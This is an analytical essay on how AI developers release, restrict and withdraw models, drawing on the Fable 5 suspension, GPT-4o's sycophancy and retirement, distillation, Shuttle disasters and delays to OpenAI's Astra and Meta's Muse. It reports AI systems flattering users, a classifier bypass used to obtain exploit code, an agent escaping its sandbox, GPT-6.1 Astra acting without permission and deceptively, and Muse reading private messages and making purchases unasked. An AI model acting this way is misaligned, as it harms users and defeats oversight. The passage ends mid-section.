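On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government and that the government had approved its release.

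Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

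On 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* records that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic therefore took less than five hours to withdraw a model it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

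The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A source told Herrera and Nolan that a few weeks earlier the government had asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so. It could cut off just that company because it knew who its selected customers were. A developer can still withdraw a model it has opened to the public, but may be unable to cut off only the people it is worried about.

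The Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it went offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that, in over 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. Fable notifies users when it has blocked a request and passes it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

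The 99 percent figure comes from Anthropic and covers one technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to such bypasses, so it should expect others besides the one it fixed. It could have trained the classifier while Fable stayed online, so withdrawal was worthwhile only if people could have done serious harm with the bypass in the meantime. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

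### Was the order justified?

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a widely used commercial model. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would essentially halt, because every developer's safeguards have similar gaps. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

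Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's later tests showed that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents and that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask.

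The government's reasons are harder to establish because officials gave different ones at different times. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported from a single unnamed source that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass and the controls. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

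In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that CAISI makes such assessments and that other departments had not needed to review the order. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if even strong safeguards seemed inadequate for a model as capable as Mythos, but Kessler did not give that explanation.

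Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon's technique produced, but its comparison doesn't settle the government's wider concern. A bypass that yields only routine results for one team may help a more determined user find a better bypass, and the underlying model was far more capable than the models that reproduced the results. Neither side had a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses in June, but Anthropic has since proposed one.

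The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, but Fable was a hosted model, and experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access. A government may therefore be able to force a quick withdrawal once, then lose the power to do so if a company challenges it in court. Sobhan reports, however, that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, which include looking for security risks and reporting malicious activity.

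### Would a developer have acted without an order?

The suspension is strong evidence that a developer can cut off a hosted model within hours. Anthropic could technically have withdrawn Fable on the morning of 12 June but did so only after the order arrived, so the suspension is weak evidence that a developer would choose to withdraw a model without an order.

The two sides describe that morning differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays Politico's report that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says the company received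 no details and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic declining to withdraw the model while it looked into the problem.

That may have been good judgment, and the later tests support it. But a company reluctant to interrupt a successful launch would probably also have called the evidence minor. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had released its most capable public model three days earlier. As with the concerns recorded in Anthropic's system cards, an outsider can't tell whether pressure played a part. The refusal does show that Anthropic would not withdraw the model that day unless someone demonstrated a serious danger.

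### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a release without a government order. It had updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

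OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others that OpenAI combines in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favored agreeable answers.

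Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of them identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a feeling the testers could not quantify. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call."

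The situation is fairly similar to Boisjoly's, although much less was at stake. The trial with users also failed in a way that matters for staged release. It measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so the fault looked like an improvement.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

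OpenAI's reversal of the update is good evidence that a release can be withdrawn, but the conditions were favorable. Anyone reading the model's replies could recognize the fault, so OpenAI heard about it quickly. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice, or helped a few skilled attackers, might have drawn no complaints. OpenAI also had the previous version ready to restore, and users had been content with it a few days earlier, so the company lost little by reversing the update. Anthropic had to withdraw its newest product and had no equally capable model to replace it.

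Even here, restoring the old version could not undo any rash decisions users had made over the weekend. OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future launches over behavior problems, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.

### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI found it harder to make a withdrawal last. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing list of models. ChatGPT moved their existing conversations to the nearest version of GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

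Users protested immediately. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and all of them could select it again by 12 August. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

People objected to the removal of GPT-4o for personal reasons as well as work reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a 2026 analysis of 1,482 posts about the removal, found signs of personal attachment to the model in 402 of them, or about 27 percent. Other posts came from people who had spent a long time learning how the model behaved and building their work around its answers. One called losing GPT-4o without notice a huge blow to business. The analysis covers only people who posted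 about the removal, so it is weak evidence of how common such attachment is among users generally.

The protest grew into a movement called Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that its members objected not only to the loss of the model but also to notice periods, the pace of retirement and replacements that weren't ready. Some argued that a company should have limited power to change a model people rely on.

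OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that it had improved the personality of newer models in response to the complaints, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still have been several hundred thousand people. Even this withdrawal was partial, because the model remained available through the API.

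OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify its product, so the model's quick return is not evidence that the company would restore one it considered dangerous. It does show that withdrawing a model causes more disruption as use grows. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for more than a year, whereas Fable had been public for three days when it went offline. Few people could have built much around Fable in that time, although a British member of parliament told reporters that hospitals had already been using it. A developer that expects to discover faults slowly will often be trying to withdraw a model after people have come to depend on it.

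Sometimes the danger a model poses is that users come to depend on it. Shortly before GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the users most at risk from such a model may be among those most opposed to losing it, and a sudden cutoff could also hurt them.

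Platformer argues that companies should give users at least several months to move to another model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception is sensible, but someone has to decide quickly whether it applies. In Fable's case, the company and the government could not agree on whether it did, even after both saw the same report. A developer could reduce the conflict between giving notice and acting quickly by telling customers at the start which models it might withdraw without notice, so that customers such as hospitals would keep a substitute ready.

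### What remains after the model is gone

Anyone who had used Fable to find a software vulnerability before the suspension still knew about it afterwards. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate bypasses it missed at the time. Those records might show what an attacker learned, and the software's makers could then fix the vulnerability. But Anthropic would first have to find the relevant exchange among an enormous number of others, and the fix would come too late for anyone already attacked.

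Competitors can also keep some of the model's abilities through distillation. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to answer in the same way. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors who are only permitted to use those models as customers do it.

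Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not have looked unusual for a busy customer. In September, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that began in July and had found related activity by more than 15,000 users.

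Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and neither accusation is independent proof that a particular model was trained on stolen answers. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a later report that both companies relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train new models, but notes that nobody has published account records or training data to confirm it.

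The best independent evidence is Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), for which reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. They found that distillation of American models had spread from research into mainstream industrial use, and that some companies had built software to automate it. Reuters also concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The practice is not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique.

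Distillation is therefore a partial, gradual version of losing the weights. The developer can withdraw the original model, but not a student that another company has already trained. If that company publishes the student's weights, the copied skills become permanently available to anyone. The danger depends on which skills the student acquires. Safeguards that block help with cyberattacks also keep such help out of the student's training data, but they let through ordinary programming skill, which attackers can also use. The other company may also give the student weaker safeguards, or none.

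Developers can limit the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newer defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and that it often bans their accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. People familiar with the reported Astra campaigns said these defenses had pushed the Chinese companies toward OpenAI, so one developer's defenses may partly shift the copying to another. If Anthropic's figures are right, a distiller would need roughly 10 to 100 times as long to collect the same data from Claude. Withdrawing a model after a few weeks would then prevent much of the copying, but waiting a year might leave very little to prevent.

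## Whether repeated releases improve judgment or wear it down

Cutting off access to a model early limits how much people can copy from it, but someone at the company first has to decide that a warning is serious. People who favor staged release expect developers to get better at judging warnings with practice, because they learn from every release and no single date matters much when the next release is only weeks away. Critics expect developers to get worse, because every release that passes without trouble makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

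The Space Shuttle program also involved repeated launches. Challenger's last launch was the program's 25th flight. NASA and Thiokol had learned of problems with the booster seals during the 24 earlier flights, but they launched anyway.

### Damage that became acceptable

NASA and Thiokol originally expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 pressure test, when the joint opened slightly under load instead of closing. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered. NASA kept the design, although Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving it unchanged "unacceptable."

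On the second space shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight. When two more O-rings came back damaged in February 1984, engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, which left a margin of about 5 percent. NASA approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur.

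From then on, NASA treated damage within the calculated limit as normal. In April 1985, gas eroded a ring where a booster joined its nozzle to a depth of 0.171 inches, although the latest calculation had put the maximum at 0.070 inches. Such a large error was a good reason to stop trusting the calculation, but NASA kept flying. One commissioner later suggested to Mulloy that NASA had loosened its criteria for flying as the damage grew. Mulloy agreed that this was true in the case where a primary ring had failed.

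Meanwhile, the engineers' understanding was improving. After the coldest flight, in January 1985, Thiokol produced an 18-page briefing that linked the damage to low temperature. By NASA's top-level review, the analysis had become a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close its formal record of the seal problem, even though engineers were still working on a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who wrote the request, testified that he wrote it because he was asked to. Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch, so it didn't come up as an open constraint in the review for that flight. Mulloy called the entry an error.

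The earlier flights also contained evidence that nobody had found. The day before the launch, managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found that seals had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was only about 1 in 300.

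The lack of a disaster was much weaker evidence. Even if the Shuttle had a 5 percent chance of being lost on each flight, it would have had about a 29 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely.

### Normalization of deviance

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. He thought people lowered their standards a little each time because they "got away with it last time."

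Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision, disagrees. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because the engineering analysis and the success of later flights had convinced people that flying was safe. She calls this process the normalization of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes as people gradually redefining something abnormal as normal.

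Vaughan's explanation differs from go fever because normalization can happen without a deadline. If she is right, many people at NASA already regarded seal damage as normal before the launch-eve meeting began. A rule set in advance doesn't necessarily help, because people may base it on what they have come to accept. NASA set its 0.090-inch limit before the flights it applied to, but only after rings had started coming back damaged.

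NASA lost a second shuttle in February 2003, when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) states that foam may have come off on every mission. Foam from one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, had come off on 10 percent of the flights for which visible evidence existed. The board found a "pattern of acceptance" at NASA, which had tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's list of other causes, including schedule pressure and treating the Shuttle as operational when it was still developmental.

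NASA accepted the foam even after a public inquiry had described how it came to accept the seal damage. The board's findings are not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, since she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The history of foam loss doesn't depend on her theory, but other explanations, such as a shortage of money or staff, could also fit it.

Vaughan also sees an advantage in a slow buildup, because it gives people more chances to intervene. NASA had such chances for years, so they are not enough by themselves.

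### When failures teach

SpaceX has tested its Starship rocket very differently. It launched the first complete Starship in April 2023 with nobody aboard. Several engines failed, the rocket began to tumble, and it broke up about four minutes after liftoff. The exhaust also dug a crater under the launch pad. SpaceX installed a water-cooled steel plate there, changed how the rocket's two stages separate, and flew again in November. This time all 33 booster engines kept running during the ascent and the stages separated, but SpaceX then lost both.

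SpaceX could absorb these losses, and its engineers could use each one to improve the next rocket. But some failures also affected people outside the company. In January 2025, another Starship broke up in flight, dropping debris around the Turks and Caicos Islands and forcing airliners to divert.

The two programs suggest that repetition improves judgment under four conditions. People need to learn the result of one attempt before they make the next. They need to see near misses, because disasters are usually too rare to learn from. Failures must be tolerable, including for bystanders, and someone who recognizes a warning must be free to stop.

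NASA often had prompt feedback and visible near misses, since it recovered most of the boosters from the sea and engineers could measure the damaged rings. But a failure could kill the crew, and the Commission found that management never called for grounding the Shuttle while the problem remained unsolved. NASA had most of the information it needed but didn't act on it, even though Ray's objection, the 0.171-inch erosion and the cold-weather damage all gave it reason to stop.

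AI developers get prompt feedback on some faults but not others. Users noticed within days that OpenAI's GPT-4o update had made the model flatter them, but Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the break-ins its models had committed during testing. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls OpenAI's release pace "breakneck". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and was planning GPT-6.1 Astra for October. If a developer released a model every month and took seven months to discover a fault, people could by then be using about seven newer models that might have the same fault.

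Developers do learn from failures, however. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face took eight days to arrive.

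This is a large improvement, though two incidents are too few to show how reliable the new monitoring is. OpenAI had improved its monitoring after investigating the July attack, so it learned from a failure it had noticed. A series of releases that seemed uneventful would have given it less reason to change anything. But the July attack also did real harm, some of it to Hugging Face.

### What a week of delay costs

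A developer's freedom to stop depends partly on what it loses by waiting. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that developers recover "a significant fraction" of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He added that every week of delay cuts into this period (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Suppose a developer earns this money evenly over four months, until a rival releases its next model on a fixed date. A week's delay would cost the developer about 6 percent of the money, and a 27-day delay more than a fifth. The real loss could be smaller, because customers might keep paying for an older model or the rival might also be late. Ball was arguing against government limits on access to new models, so he had reason to emphasize the cost of delay, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

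Frequent releases don't necessarily relieve the pressure to launch. A developer that misses a date in September may be able to release the model in October, whereas a planetary probe that misses its launch window may have to wait years. But the developer can lose money every week it waits, even without a fixed deadline. This pressure can affect how long it tests a model as well as the final decision to release it.

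News outlets reported shortened testing well before 2026. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before its May launch, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient testing, including automation.

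Both explanations could be partly true. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and longer testing isn't necessarily better. But people need time to investigate unexpected results, and having only a few days makes it harder to act on what they find. The reports relied heavily on unnamed sources and don't establish that shorter testing led OpenAI to release a model it should have withheld.

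The evidence from GPT-5.2 is weaker. OpenAI released the model on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Google had recently released Gemini 3 Pro, and Altman had responded by declaring a "code red" and moving staff and computing resources to ChatGPT. Fortune reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week.

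Selected customers had tested GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI had built the model before the code red. This supports Simo's account that OpenAI didn't build it in response to Google. Competition may still have affected the release date, since a company can hurry a finished model to market. The customers were also testing how well the model performed, which doesn't show that it is safe.

### OpenAI holds back Astra

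OpenAI and Meta also delayed or restricted products in 2026. These decisions are evidence that developers can wait, but they are few, and much of the information about them comes from the companies. A company has more reason to publicize its caution than to reveal that it overruled a warning and released a model anyway. The known cases therefore can't establish how often developers show restraint when they should.

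On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the safeguards its framework required. The company was acting partly on a rule it had published in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical threshold, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

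OpenAI paused some of its work before it had established that Astra was over the threshold. It treated its inability to rule out a danger as sufficient reason to pause, which reversed the burden of proof Lund described.

Outside events probably influenced the decision too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra's capabilities and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for stronger safeguards. Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, thought OpenAI should have paused Astra sooner after the attack. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the attack, but a weakness in the company's test environments could matter for any capable model it tested there.

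The company still wanted to release Astra widely. In a post quoted in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026), Altman said OpenAI needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long!" On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it considered Astra Critical. It began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

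OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The framework required strong safeguards but left people at OpenAI, advised by a group of the company's leaders, to judge when they were good enough. A pre-set rule therefore contributed to the pause, but its length depended largely on their judgment.

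Twenty-seven days may have been enough, since OpenAI could already have been preparing some of the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises software that others install. The Next Web reported that the tests used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The results are some evidence that Astra was more likely to exceed its instructions than the earlier models, but they don't show how often the released version would do so.

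### GPT-6.1 Astra stays unreleased

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and telling users what it had done. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

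OpenAI had been trying to make GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent. Mint reports that the model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task was difficult, but sometimes continued without asking permission. The improvement and the fault may have had the same source. GPT-4o's flattery had also come with an apparent benefit, users' approval, which hid the problem. With Astra, OpenAI noticed the problem before release and gave it more weight than the improvement.

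It is unclear whether Jain's "bar" was a limit that OpenAI set before testing or a judgment it reached after seeing the results. The company may also have wanted to avoid another public failure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, another model had accessed an Australian health database, and a few days earlier the company had announced a pause in some work on its most capable models. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI used its discretion rather than following a preset rule, and that outside pressure made restraint easier.

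The timing is evidence against go fever, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, where it might have promoted the model. But GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship model to sell. This supports the claim that frequent releases make each one less important. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harder if customers had been waiting two years for a new model.

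Comparing each model with its predecessor could also help developers notice when standards are slipping. If they refuse to release a model that is less safe than the previous one, they avoid NASA's pattern of accepting steadily more damage. This works only if the earlier model was acceptable and the tests measure the right faults. If a developer makes an exception for one worse model, it will judge the next model by a lower standard.

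### Meta's long delay and quick release

Muse is a Meta agent that can operate users' apps, send emails and make purchases. Meta delayed it for months and then released it while employees were still reporting safety problems. Meta also released a model called Muse Spark in April 2026.

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company had postponed the agent in April to make it more secure. According to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, he said the extra work let Muse "cross the threshold" of Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance. The decision followed a pre-set rule if Meta set those requirements before the delay, but was closer to discretion if it developed them along the way.

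Zuckerberg's account suggests that Meta used its own discretion in delaying Muse. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he presented the delay as an example of how companies can act responsibly. In his post, which ETV Bharat published in full, he wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "as part of our day-to-day work". He argued that companies have strong incentives to make agents safe because people won't use agents that disobey them and companies face legal liability for harm.

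Competition may have had the opposite effect. In August, an agent from Instinct, a startup with 14 employees, was becoming popular. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* cites three people who knew about a meeting that month. They said Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's competitive edge and declared its agent, Muse, ready despite the risks. Two of them said the executives he met with knew that, in a recent test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release.

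If the three people are right, Meta chose to delay Muse and then ended the delay because of outside pressure. This would closely resemble go fever, since the company had taken safety concerns seriously for months and then gave them less weight when a rival threatened its position. If Meta is right, it released Muse because the agent had finally met its requirements. Employees' reports during launch week don't settle the disagreement, because even a product that meets reasonable requirements will have faults. But the reports were serious, and in one case Muse had bypassed restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos.

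The Indian Express judged the decision a success so far, with only a few safety problems and 1.8 million daily Muse users. That judgment is reasonable as a measure of commercial success but is poor evidence that the risk was acceptable. A company that gains an early lead by releasing a product despite warnings learns that doing so can be profitable, whether or not it was lucky.

By November, the Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* had carried a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts about Muse's unwanted actions. Employees reported that Muse had read private messages, booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission and sent them bank balances that weren't theirs. Reuters worked with staff at the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and confirmed that Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone and an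 Apple laptop in ways users might not expect. Apple then changed its operating system, which largely prevented this access on its computers.

Meta called the problems "isolated incidents" and said it had already dealt with many of them. Its employees had a channel for reporting faults, and Meta can update Muse, so it has better opportunities to learn than NASA had between Shuttle flights. The market incentive Zuckerberg described looks weaker, since people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times and about a quarter of those who set up accounts returned each day. However, some users may not have known about the problems.

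Meta said that Muse had made up many of the messages that seemed to come from other people's accounts. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were also invented or belonged to real customers. If they were real, Muse was leaking private data between accounts, which would be more serious than inventing balances. Meta can find out by checking its records, but not by counting the users who have had no trouble.

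## How much a pre-set rule is worth when a decision can be reversed

When a decision can't be undone, there is good reason to wait for more information before making it. But a developer gains from binding itself to a rule in advance only if its judgment at the time would be worse than the rule. People who cite Challenger often leave out this condition when they argue that developers need a rule because a decision is irreversible.

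Whether a release can be reversed is a separate question from whether the developer needs a pre-set rule. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so even a developer with excellent judgment should hesitate before doing it, but it doesn't need a rule to make it hesitate. If a developer has poor judgment, it may need a rule even for hosted models, because withdrawal can come too late.

### The value of waiting

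Economists worked out the case for waiting in the 1970s, mostly by thinking about land use. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version in 1974. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) applied similar reasoning to a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If a government delays the road, it can still build it the next year, but it can't get the forest back after building.

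Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in two periods. A planner decides now whether to develop some land, and learns before the second period what the land would be worth developed or preserved. A planner who waits can then choose whichever is better, while one who builds now is stuck with development. Option value is what the planner gains by keeping the choice open until more information arrives. If *B* and *P* are the future benefits of building and preserving, and E stands for an average over the possible outcomes, it equals:

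E[max(*B*, *P*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*P*])

Option value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. Henry showed that planners who consider only the average outcome they expect today make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility counts against an act, not that people should avoid all irreversible acts. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty, and that delay can also cause irreversible losses, as when the climate warms while governments study it. The OECD also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly.

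When nobody is hurrying them, people seem to understand the value of keeping their options open. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports that participants who expected more information later tended to make choices that were easier to reverse. But choosing an investment portfolio in an experiment is quite unlike telling a major customer on the eve of a launch that it should be delayed.

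### What a developer can learn only by releasing

OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that some lessons come only from use. Fisher and Hanemann accept similar reasoning about land, where the case for some development is stronger if people can learn its consequences only by developing some of the land. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth developing. But a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down, and Fisher and Hanemann think environmental decisions are more often like this.

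AI developers can learn about a model's risks both by testing it before release and by releasing it in a limited way. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful purposes before publishing it, so it could study that danger without releasing anything. It is harder to predict in a laboratory how millions of people will use a chatbot, but a developer can learn about this from a limited hosted release before committing to a wider one. Publishing the weights would teach the developer still more about what people do with altered copies, but it could no longer use those lessons to correct the release.

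Delay can also help even if the developer learns nothing from it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delaying an action is worthwhile if the action will become more beneficial in the meantime. This was much of the reason for restricting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, since each software vulnerability fixed before a public release reduces the harm that the release can do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser while the public still had no access.

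### Why a rule needs a further premise

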